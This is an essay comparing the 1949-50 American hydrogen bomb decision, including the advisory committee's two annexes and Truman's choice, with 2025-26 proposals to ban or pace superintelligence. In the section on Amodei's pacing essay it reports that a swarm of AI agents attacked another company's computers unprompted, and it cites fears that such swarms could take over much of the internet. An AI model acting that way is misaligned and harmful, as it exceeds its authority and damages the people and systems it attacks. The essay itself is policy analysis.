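# The hydrogen bomb decision as an analogy in debates over restraining superintelligence

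## The decision of 1949–50 and today's proposals to restrain superintelligence

The hydrogen bomb decision was the United States government's choice, between September 1949 and January 1950, to develop a weapon far more powerful than its atomic bombs. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, chiefly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap and a designer can keep adding more of it, so the weapon's yield has no fixed upper limit. People in the 1940s called it "the Super". The government's scientific advisers recommended against developing it, but President Harry Truman went ahead.

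People now cite the episode in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers do not generally agree that any existing system qualifies. Some people who want governments to restrain such AI see 1949 as a chance that Washington missed. Others, who think restraint is futile or dangerous, conclude from the same episode that Truman had no choice.

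### From the first Soviet atomic bomb to the first Soviet hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman told the public on 23 September. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed what followed in a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books. On 5 October Lewis Strauss wrote to his fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. He wanted an intensive effort on the Super, as large if necessary as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon pressed the same case, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy.

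The AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee (GAC), a panel of nine scientists and engineers under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The eight members who met in Washington on 29 and 30 October advised against the Super; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. The AEC's five commissioners then split three to two against it, with their chairman, David Lilienthal, in the majority. Truman received their divided opinions on 9 November and ten days later appointed a special committee of three: Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, submitted a paper in favour of going ahead. On 31 January 1950 the special committee also recommended going ahead. In a deliberately understated announcement the same day, Truman said he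 had directed the AEC to "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In early March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Nobody in the United States yet knew how to build the hydrogen bomb Truman had ordered. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with a workable design in 1951. In their design, radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate fusion stage, which then burns far more efficiently than fuel that is merely heated. The United States tested it at a Pacific atoll on 1 November 1952, in a test called Mike. The first Soviet thermonuclear test followed in August 1953, but that device had a single stage and took only part of its energy from fusion. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb of the Teller–Ulam kind until November 1955. The American lead was therefore about nine months or about three years, depending on which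 Soviet test one counts, and it is useful to check which one a writer means.

### What the advisers recommended

The report that the General Advisory Committee (1949) sent to Lilienthal opposed developing the Super but supported other work on nuclear weapons. Its opening part proposed producing more fissionable material, making atomic bombs usable on the battlefield, and starting a new reactor project. The members also "strongly" favoured work on boosted bombs, in which a little fusion fuel raises the yield of a fission explosion.

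Some of their reasons were technical. Neither calculation nor any experiment short of exploding a bomb could show whether a given design would work, so exploring the weapon meant developing it. They still thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected an explosion some hundreds of times as powerful as that of existing bombs, with damage over hundreds of square miles, but could not tell whether it would be cheaper than fission bombs per square mile destroyed. They thought a weapon of that size had no use against military targets alone, and that relying on it would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

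All eight hoped the world could somehow avoid the weapon, were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative in developing it, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They also wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. They disagreed about what sort of promise the country should make.

Six of them (Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant, Lee DuBridge, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith and Oliver Buckley) signed the majority annex. They wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced", and they wanted the American commitment to be unqualified. They thought the existing stock of atomic bombs would suffice for reprisals if the Soviets built one anyway. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed in the minority annex that the president declare the development wrong on ethical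 grounds and at the same time invite other nations to join in a pledge not to build such weapons.

The majority annex is a case for unilateral restraint, in which one side gives up a technology whatever its rival does. Fermi and Rabi sought reciprocal restraint, in which one side gives it up on condition that the rival does too. The two positions would have led to different policies if Moscow had refused the pledge, or signed it and then tested a bomb. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' debate, find that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building the Super even if the Soviets built it. Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would then have to build it too.

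Later writers often merge the two annexes into a single verdict of "the scientists", and their wording makes this easy to do. The harshest moral language in the document is in the minority annex, where Fermi and Rabi call the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They do not write in their annex that the United States should build it if others decline the pledge. That condition appears in the body of the report, signed by Oppenheimer, which states that some members would make the commitment depend on the Soviet response. Anyone who reads only the annexes can miss it. The majority soften their "never" in the next sentence, where they write that mankind would be better off without a demonstration of the weapon "until the present climate of world opinion changes". This is a condition of a sort, but it is vague and does not depend on a Soviet promise.

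Merging the two positions weakens the arguments of both critics and admirers. A critic who shows that unilateral restraint was naive in 1949 has not refuted Fermi and Rabi. An admirer who cites the GAC's unanimous advice can fairly claim eight votes against an all-out effort at that moment, but only six for never building the bomb.

Of the leading figures, only Teller held a consistent position on the hydrogen bomb, and Galison and Bernstein wrote partly to correct the picture of two fixed camps. During the war Oppenheimer and Fermi both recommended work on the Super, and in June 1945 a panel on which they sat with Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton ranked thermonuclear weapons first among the subjects it wanted pursued. Late in 1945 Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence all turned against the Super on moral grounds. By early 1947 Fermi was urging the work again, and Oppenheimer and Conant,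 with some doubts, were endorsing it as government advisers. The Soviet test turned these three back against it, while Lawrence campaigned for the bomb. Oppenheimer shifted again after Teller and Ulam found their design. He later testified that he could not imagine the October report having the same tone if its signatories had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951. These reversals do not refute the arguments in the two annexes, but they make it harder to treat the GAC as a body of settled conviction that a president overrode.

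### How Truman decided

Hardly anyone outside the government knew there was a decision to make. A senator let the subject slip on television on 1 November, but no newspaper reported it for nearly three weeks. Substantial press accounts appeared only in mid-January. They infuriated Truman and made him hurry, because he wanted to act before a public debate could pressure him.

The special committee was supposed to advise Truman, but it met only twice. The first meeting went so badly, with Johnson and Lilienthal at odds, that Acheson spent the following weeks shuttling between them. Meanwhile, advocates of the bomb went straight to the president. McMahon sent him a 5,000-word brief, and Johnson gave him the Joint Chiefs' paper without waiting for the rest of the committee. The chiefs did not ask for a crash programme, but they argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have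 the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else. They added that other countries might see a public renunciation as the first step towards giving up atomic weapons altogether, and might realign themselves accordingly. By 19 January Truman was telling his staff that the paper made good sense.

The meeting of 31 January lasted seven minutes. Truman had not read the analysis that came with the committee's two pages of recommendations, and he cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret. Accounts of what he said differ. Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson, recorded that Truman asked "Can the Russians do it?", saw everyone nod, and replied "we have no choice". Truman himself remembered asking them what the hell they were waiting for. Later writers have based their argument from necessity on the first version, but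 the second suggests that Truman had made up his mind some time before.

Other evidence also suggests that Truman had already made up his mind. Sidney Souers, his chief aide for national security, said in 1954 that he was sure the president's mind "was made up at the very beginning" and that the White House had wanted to show the country an orderly process. Four days after the announcement, Eben Ayers, an assistant press secretary, noted in his diary that Truman had called the whole thing settled since the previous autumn, when the AEC's budget received $300 million. Truman also told Ayers that the country needed the bomb if only to bargain with the Russians. But Souers was speaking four years later, Truman had reason to present a contested decision as already settled, and funding the AEC was not the same as ordering it to build the Super. Still, the testimony fits with Bundy's finding that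 in October 1949 Truman, through Souers, encouraged Strauss to press the matter forward. Truman probably leaned towards the bomb from the start and then heard nothing that might have changed his mind.

Bundy's main complaint is that Truman never heard Fermi and Rabi's idea. As far as the record shows, nobody asked either man to elaborate it. The special committee's staff did not study it, and there is no evidence that Acheson did. Truman was offered a choice between renouncing the weapon alone and pursuing it, and Bundy thinks he chose correctly. But Bundy considers the question too narrow and blames Truman for not asking a better one. This complaint is hard to reconcile with Souers's testimony, because if Truman had already made up his mind in October, another option in January would probably have changed little.

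### What people now propose for superintelligence

Proposals to restrain superintelligence come in two kinds, which are as easily confused as the two annexes. A prohibition bars everyone from building superintelligence, either permanently or until some condition is met. Under a slowdown, developers still build it, but later and with checks along the way.

The best-known call for a prohibition is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published on 22 October 2025. Its preamble defines superintelligence, much as above, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), used the looser definition "vastly more capable than humans" and named among the signatories Hinton, a pioneer of the field,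 Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a single sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting it: a broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in.

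One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that this was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that an open letter had asked for in 2023. "Global" is his reading, and a natural one, but the sentence contains nothing about who should impose the ban or what one country should do if another refuses. Its two conditions concern safety and consent, not a rival's actions. Signatories can therefore disagree on the point that divided the GAC. People who want the United States to stop alone can sign it, as can people who want a treaty first.

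Employees of the AI companies asked for something much more modest than a ban or an immediate slowdown. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 names and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies. The signatories start from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, with effects on the speed of progress that nobody can predict well. They ask the American government to support joint work with other countries on the technical means and oversight needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,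 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these are tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.

Six weeks later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did ask for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's computers, those of Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent them on safety. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

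Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek whatever understanding they can reach with authoritarian ones. In September, Anthropic committed itself to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did, but slowing down was to depend on others. The plan is also not even-handed toward China. According to The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China at the same time, so that no slowdown lets Beijing overtake the United States. Fermi and Rabi attached nothing similar to their pledge.

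Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei, as did several other heads of AI companies in broad terms. Donald Trump, now in Truman's position, disagreed. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (The Straits Times), he said that "Whoever wins AI, wins", that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, and that the alarm was "a hoax". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner 2026) counts this as his third rebuff to calls for safety rules in three days. *'Traitors, Beware'* (NDTV Profit) summarises his argument that the government already has ample criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that further guardrails would put the American lead at risk, to China's benefit. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI,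 suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. He in effect recommended that the companies restrain themselves unilaterally, at their own expense. If their unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, they were free to slow down by themselves and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

To Alberto, writing in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, all this looked "a lot like Oppenheimer vs Truman". The comparison is apt about who holds the power but fits the proposals less well. Oppenheimer and his five co-signatories wanted the Super never to exist, whereas Amodei wants advanced AI to exist and is building it. Nobody on the GAC proposed developing the Super slightly later and in a more orderly way.

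Despite Trump's refusal, his administration set up a channel with China that same autumn for reporting AI incidents. It also produced a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In that essay, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, published by Diario TI, reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. After building a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Amodei prefers capability thresholds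 to caps on computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and no developer could pass them without matching gains in safety. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Supporters of a prohibition were not satisfied. Representative Greg Casar answered the same night that "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", and pointed to a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, describes the bill as a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. That goes further than the 2025 statement, whose signatories would lift their prohibition once its conditions hold, and is the closest thing in current politics to the "never" of the majority annex. However, an American statute alone restrains only those whom American law can reach. Mowshowitz, writing on 3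 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind Amodei's plan. Anthropic hopes to lead the field and so draw its competitors towards better safety practices, but he pointed out that this also draws them faster towards superintelligence.

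## How each side uses the decision, and what its argument assumes

Writers on AI often draw on nuclear history, but rarely on the GAC's report. The best evidence for this is Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 research and policy works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Two episodes recur in her account. One is the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, along with the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before any bomb existed. The other is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work, and which the Soviet Union rejected. Hatz mentions neither the hydrogen bomb decision nor the GAC, though some of the 43 works may touch on them in passing.

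The hydrogen bomb decision falls between the early proposals and the later agreements that Hatz's review covers. This is a little odd, because one of the studies she reviews treats 1944 to 1951 as a single period in which radical proposals got a serious hearing, and the GAC met within that period. But the examples she takes from the study are the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on international control, and the Baruch Plan that grew out of it. She finds that more recent work tends to look at later treaties and at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

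Her search covered research and policy papers in English up to August 2025, so it leaves out most journalism and all arguments from 2026. But journalists have mostly picked the same years. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, from September 2026, notes that many people compare the alarm over AI with the alarm over the atomic bomb, when leading scientists called for international control. Alberto's line about Oppenheimer and Truman is an exception, but he uses it to predict who will win, not to argue that Truman was wrong.

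The hydrogen bomb decision of October 1949 is a closer precedent for giving up a technology in advance than the atomic bomb debate of 1946. Nobody had a hydrogen bomb in 1949, and the question was whether to create one, as it is now with superintelligence. In 1946 the atomic bomb already existed, and governments were arguing over who should control it. A writer who discusses only the atomic bomb has not made an argument about the General Advisory Committee (GAC), even though Oppenheimer was involved in both episodes.

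The writers discussed below use nuclear history to support four different claims: that the next step in AI is enormous, that Washington once missed a chance to hold back, that Washington had no choice, and that people who build dangerous things have obligations to everyone else.

### The Super as a measure of scale

The most developed comparison with the hydrogen bomb is about the size of the step to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, opens the superintelligence chapter of *Situational Awareness* with a passage called "The Bomb and The Super". He thinks the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb mattered about as much as the invention of the atomic bomb. In his view, the atomic bomb was a more efficient bombing campaign, since one device did to Hiroshima what hundreds of bombers had done to Tokyo, whereas the hydrogen bomb could annihilate a country.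 He expects a similar step from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do an expert's work, to superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner writes that the hydrogen bomb, seven years after Hiroshima, multiplied yields "a thousand-fold once again". The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of about 15 kilotons of TNT, and the Mike test of 1952 released about 10.4 megatons, roughly 690 times as much. A thousand is right to the nearest power of ten, and the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 reached 15 megatons, a thousand times the Hiroshima yield. But Mike was a refrigerated installation that no aircraft could carry, and he compares it with a fission bomb of 1945, not with the larger fission bombs of 1952.

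Destruction also grows more slowly than energy. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage rises with the cube root of the yield, so the area rises with the two-thirds power. For Mike this gives 690^(2/3), or about 80 times the area that the Hiroshima bomb destroyed. The GAC's majority allowed for this in their 1949 annex, which gives the hydrogen bomb 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but 20 to 100 times the area of damage. An 80-fold increase in area is still enough to support Aschenbrenner's point about annihilating countries.

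A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two steps share no unit, so we can't calculate whether the AI step is larger or smaller than the one from fission to fusion. Yield measures the energy a bomb releases, while Aschenbrenner measures AI progress by an input, "effective compute", which combines the computing power that goes into a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimates that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) in a decade. He thinks automated researchers could make that decade of progress in a year. He says the result would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler.

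The steps also have different causes. A fission bomb ignites the fusion fuel in a hydrogen bomb, but Teller and Ulam had to design the weapon. In Aschenbrenner's account, the first AGI systems do the research that produces their successors, with the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers at work. He concedes that this workforce would share limited computing power for its experiments, and that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, but he still expects the step to take a year or a few years at most, and possibly months. Truman had more than two years between his decision and the first test, because people had to find a design. If Aschenbrenner is right about the mechanism, a government that waits for AGI before deciding about superintelligence may have much less time than that.

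The hydrogen bomb's scale alone supports neither side. The GAC took the weapon's lack of an upper limit as a reason to stay away from it, while the Joint Chiefs thought the United States could not do without such a weapon. Aschenbrenner, who mentions neither the GAC nor Truman in the passage, leans towards the chiefs' conclusion, since he thinks the free world's survival will depend on the race to AGI. In a footnote, he also blames much of the Cold War's perversity on planners who replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without rewriting their war plans, a lesson that either side could accept.

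### The missed chance

People were calling the decision a missed chance decades before they argued about superintelligence. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the GAC's newly declassified report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and concluded that the committee had been basically correct. In his essay in The New York Review of Books, Bundy argued that the missed chance was instead the Fermi–Rabi pledge, which nobody put to Moscow. Someone who cites the missed chance as a lesson for AI has to choose between York's lesson, to listen to advisers who say stop, and Bundy's, to make the rival an offer.

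Senator Edward Markey applies the idea to AI in Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*. He writes that Oppenheimer saw that the United States should work even with its deepest antagonists to control nuclear technology, but that Washington castigated him and "kicked off a vast cold war arms race by developing hydrogen bombs". Markey doesn't mention the GAC or its two annexes, but unlike most writers on AI, he treats the hydrogen bomb as the mistake.

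His history is too simple in two places. The hydrogen bomb decision came after the first Soviet atomic test, so it may have widened the arms race but cannot have started it. He also claims that officials ignored Oppenheimer's calls for international control, but they took up a version of them. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that Oppenheimer largely wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which was revised to become the Baruch Plan. Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. If there was a missed chance in 1949, it was the second, and anyone who regrets it has to explain why a second offer would have fared better than the first. One possible answer is that a country gives up much less by promising not to test a new weapon than by handing its nuclear industry to an international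 body.

Markey wants Congress to pass his bills on children's privacy, algorithmic transparency and keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. These remedies also have little to do with renouncing a technology. The dangers he lists range from harm to teenagers' mental health to a system that designed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. He uses the hydrogen bomb to warn against haste and against refusing to talk to rivals. The stronger argument that governments should forgo superintelligence because Truman should have forgone the hydrogen bomb would need much more history than he supplies.

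### The claim that Truman had no choice

The necessity argument dates from the decision itself. In a long 1949 brief, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, McMahon called the choice one of the gravest ever to face an American president and set out to answer those who opposed a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs' paper made the argument in its simplest form, claiming that American restraint would not stop anyone else.

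In the AI debate, the technology executive Shyam Sankar comes closest to reviving the argument for building the hydrogen bomb. His *Our Freedom or Their Tyranny* quotes a warning that the Chinese could conquer America without fighting, through a growing lead in science and technology, then reveals that Edward Teller said this about the Soviet Union in 1957. Sankar draws on Teller's authority, but the passage doesn't defend the hydrogen bomb. Although Teller was the bomb's most persistent advocate, he was speaking here about scientific progress in general, seven years after Truman's decision.

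Applying Teller's 1957 warning to a different country works only if whatever made it true then is also true now. It is hard to tell whether the warning was true in 1957, because the Soviet Union never gained the lead he feared. He may have exaggerated, or the United States may have avoided defeat because it took people like him seriously.

It is hard to find a published argument that Truman was right about the hydrogen bomb and that an AI pause would therefore repeat his advisers' mistake. Opponents of a pause usually cite other nuclear episodes, or none. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* uses the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, as its example. It argues that such a treaty depends on guarantees that Washington cannot give for AI. It also argues that the time for deterring developers has passed, because Chinese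 hackers have already used systems built on freely downloadable models against Taiwanese government websites. It concludes that no sane leader would give up advanced cyber tools in the hope that somebody else will punish an attacker.

That may well be right about hacking tools, which already exist and are in use. "Too late" is a good objection to banning something that has already spread, but it doesn't apply to something nobody has built, unless the spread of today's models makes building it impossible to stop. That claim would need a separate argument.

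Homeland Security Newswire uses the Baruch Plan in a similar way. Agreements on non-proliferation became possible only after years of accidents and near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The article concludes from this that international cooperation is highly unlikely to solve today's safety concerns. But the slow pace of agreement doesn't show that the United States had to build each new weapon in the meantime.

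The other side also has a nuclear precedent. *Are you really in a race?* sets out the dates of the race against Nazi Germany. Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme in October 1941, and in June 1942 Hitler decided against a German one for practical reasons. The American project, which was meant to beat Germany to the bomb, produced the first chain reaction in Chicago that December, after Germany had dropped out. The case shows that a government can be sincere, well advised and wrong about whether it is in a race, though it is not evidence about Soviet plans in 1949.

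### What builders owe the public

Many essays about conscience start from the end of the German threat. Klare (2025) describes how the leaders at Los Alamos sped up their work in the summer of 1945, even though the original reason for the bomb had gone and many scientists opposed using it on Japan. He calls such a decision an "Oppenheimer moment". A late 2026 essay in Common Dreams concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy moral and political responsibility. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* rejects the flattering side of the comparison because the government ran the bomb project, whereas private companies run AI. All three concern the atomic bomb, and none makes an argument about the GAC.

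Nielsen (2023) is the most careful of these writers. His *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* introduced a screening of the film to an audience that included many people who work on AI. He described a senior employee of an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the employee replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". Nielsen asks what moral choices are open to people who build a technology they fear. He sets aside the usual defences of the Manhattan Project, such as the claim that nuclear deterrence has worked, because these defences played little part in the participants' thinking at the time. He was not yet confident of his own answer to this question.

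In *An 'Oppenheimer Moment' For The Progenitors Of AI*, Gardels recalls that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after opposing the hydrogen bomb and calling for cooperation with adversaries. (Gardels writes that Oppenheimer opposed its deployment, but the dispute in 1949 was about whether to develop it.) Sam Altman had just called in Beijing for Chinese and American researchers to work together on controlling AI, and Gardels feared that anti-Chinese feeling in Washington would one day do to Altman what McCarthyism did to Oppenheimer. Gardels uses the case to show how dissenters can be punished, and does not discuss whether Oppenheimer's advice was sound.

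The GAC is an awkward case for the view that responsibility follows from influence. Its eight members did what the essayists ask of scientists, but Truman overruled them, so their influence as advisers was small. Scientists also had influence because Truman could not get his bomb until someone thought of a design, but a boycott would have had to include Teller, who wanted the bomb built.

People who build a dangerous technology can also argue that someone else will build it if they refuse. The Joint Chiefs made the same argument about countries. Its weakness in both cases is that it rests on a guess about what others will do, though the guess is sometimes right. But an engineer is usually easier to replace than a country, so the argument may excuse one person and still fail to excuse the government that employs everyone in the field.

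### When an analogy supports a conclusion

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Counting them doesn't settle whether the analogy holds. "Dual use" and "has military applications" are listed as two similarities but could easily be one. "Led to arms races" is also listed as a similarity, although the two sides disagree in large part about whether AI must lead to one.

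Klyman and Piliero conclude that the differences matter more, and they base this on causes rather than on the count. Nuclear controls work partly because making a bomb requires steps that have no peaceful purpose, such as enriching uranium to bomb grade. An AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design a nerve agent, with no separate step for an inspector to look for. They also find one important similarity. A large model needs advanced chips, as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments can try to control the physical supply.

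To argue by analogy that an outcome in one case would recur in another, one has to identify what caused it, show that the same causes are present in the second case, and show that nothing new there would block them. Similarities therefore matter only if they are part of the cause, and differences only if they remove the cause or interfere with it. For example, the fact that AI is software and a bomb is metal matters a great deal if the argument is about inspection, but hardly at all if it is about a president's fear of coming second.

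People now cite the scientists' old fear of setting fire to the atmosphere to argue that fears about AI are overblown. *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender*, in Diario Las Américas, recounts that in July 1942 Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would fuse the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. The hot air would always lose more energy by radiation than it gained from fusion, so the fire would go out. Teller and two colleagues wrote this up in full in 1946, and the physicist Gregory Breit checked it again from first principles before the first hydrogen bomb test. The newspaper argues that, unlike this calculation, predictions that AI will exterminate humanity give a frightening percentage instead of a yes or no answer.

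But a calculation from known physics dispelled the fear in 1942. Nobody has a comparable calculation to show whether the developers of superintelligence would keep control of it, so the fact that the earlier fear proved unfounded doesn't show that this one is. The analogy supports only the advice to do the calculation before the test, if anyone can. Mint answers the same argument less well, by saying that only a few Manhattan Project scientists held the fear, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders think disaster is possible. That overstates their agreement, since Gardels cites a Google vice-president and his colleagues who think extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. In any case, Bethe refuted Teller by calculation, so the number of scientists who shared the fear is beside the point.

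Diario Las Américas also describes a later test, Castle Bravo, that weakens its own side's argument. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was almost inert. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The same weapons programme therefore includes both a famous fear that was groundless and a little-noticed assumption that led to a death, so a writer can support either side by citing only one of them.

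Hatz defends nuclear analogies against the complaint that nuclear technology and AI are too different. She points out that analogies can supply concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make bold proposals respectable, all without a close match. This is fair for concepts and proposals but less convincing for warnings. Several of the works she reviews treat the Baruch Plan as a warning against schemes that freeze one country's lead. That warning depends on a claim about why the plan failed, and like any other prediction, it applies to AI only if the same cause would make an AI agreement fail.

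### What a single case can show

Hatz also notes that the historians admit there is only one nuclear age to learn from and that nobody can rerun it with a different decision. A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens, and this one provides two useful facts for anyone designing a process for deciding about AI. The GAC shows that leading weapons scientists can advise a government against a more powerful weapon while a rival is catching up. The weeks that followed show that a president can decide without hearing the most promising alternative.

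We can't learn how often restraint works from a single case, and in this one nobody tried it. Truman went ahead, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had two-stage hydrogen bombs by the end of 1955. That outcome is about equally likely whether the Soviet Union was bound to build one regardless or Stalin would have accepted a mutual pledge, because nobody offered him one. So people can't use the arms race to prove either that Truman was wrong or that he had no choice. They would need evidence about what Moscow would have done.

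Even the outcome of the decision is not yet settled. Many people think the hydrogen bomb turned out tolerably well because nuclear deterrence has kept the peace between the great powers. Nielsen replies that he will be more impressed if deterrence lasts a thousand years, since nuclear weapons have existed for less than one human lifetime.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

The case for restraint rests on six premises, which apply both to the Super in 1949 and to superintelligence now.

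1. A government can define the technology precisely enough to give it up and still keep the neighbouring work it wants. Unilateral and reciprocal restraint both need this.
2. Each side would notice a secret programme early enough to respond. Reciprocal restraint needs this. Unilateral restraint doesn't, since it holds whatever the rival does.
3. Somebody has the authority to stop the work and can resist the people who gain from it. Both forms need this, and reciprocal restraint needs it in both countries.
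4. A country is better off if nobody has the technology than if it has it, whether alone or alongside its rival. Both forms need this.
5. If the rival builds the technology anyway, a country that held back is no worse off than if it had built it too. Only unilateral restraint needs this.
6. The rival would hold back if it could expect the same in return. Only reciprocal restraint needs this.

The necessity argument needs three.

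7. The rival is able to build the technology.
8. The rival will build it whatever we do. This contradicts premise 6.
9. Being without the technology when the rival has it is worse than both having it. This contradicts premise 5.

Anyone on either side who offers 1949 as evidence, and not just as an illustration, must also assume that whatever made these claims true or false at the time applies to AI as well.

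Truman's reported question to his special committee, "Can the Russians do it?", covers only premise 7. A country that can build a weapon may still be willing to bargain it away. The Joint Chiefs' paper had supplied premises 8 and 9, but nobody at the seven-minute meeting seems to have examined premise 8. Denying premise 2 would have supported the argument almost as well, because a promise that nobody can check is worth little even if the other side says it is willing to make one.

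Fermi accepted premise 9. On that point he was closer to the Joint Chiefs than to Oppenheimer, but he disagreed with the chiefs about whether a pledge was worth trying. The six signatories of the majority annex rejected the premise because they thought America's atomic bombs were enough for reprisals.

Premises 6 and 8 are stated as if the rival's answer were certain, but a government has to work with odds. Call the value to one country of a world where neither side has the technology N, of a world where both have it B, and of a world where only the rival has it R. Suppose that N is the best of the three and R the worst, and that the rival will certainly build if we do. Let q be the chance that it holds back if we do. Building then yields B. Holding back yields qN + (1 − q)R. Holding back is the better bet when

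q > (B − R) ÷ (N − R).

If B lies a quarter of the way up from R to N, a chance of slightly more than one in four is enough. So neither supporters of restraint nor their opponents have to establish whether the rival can be trusted.

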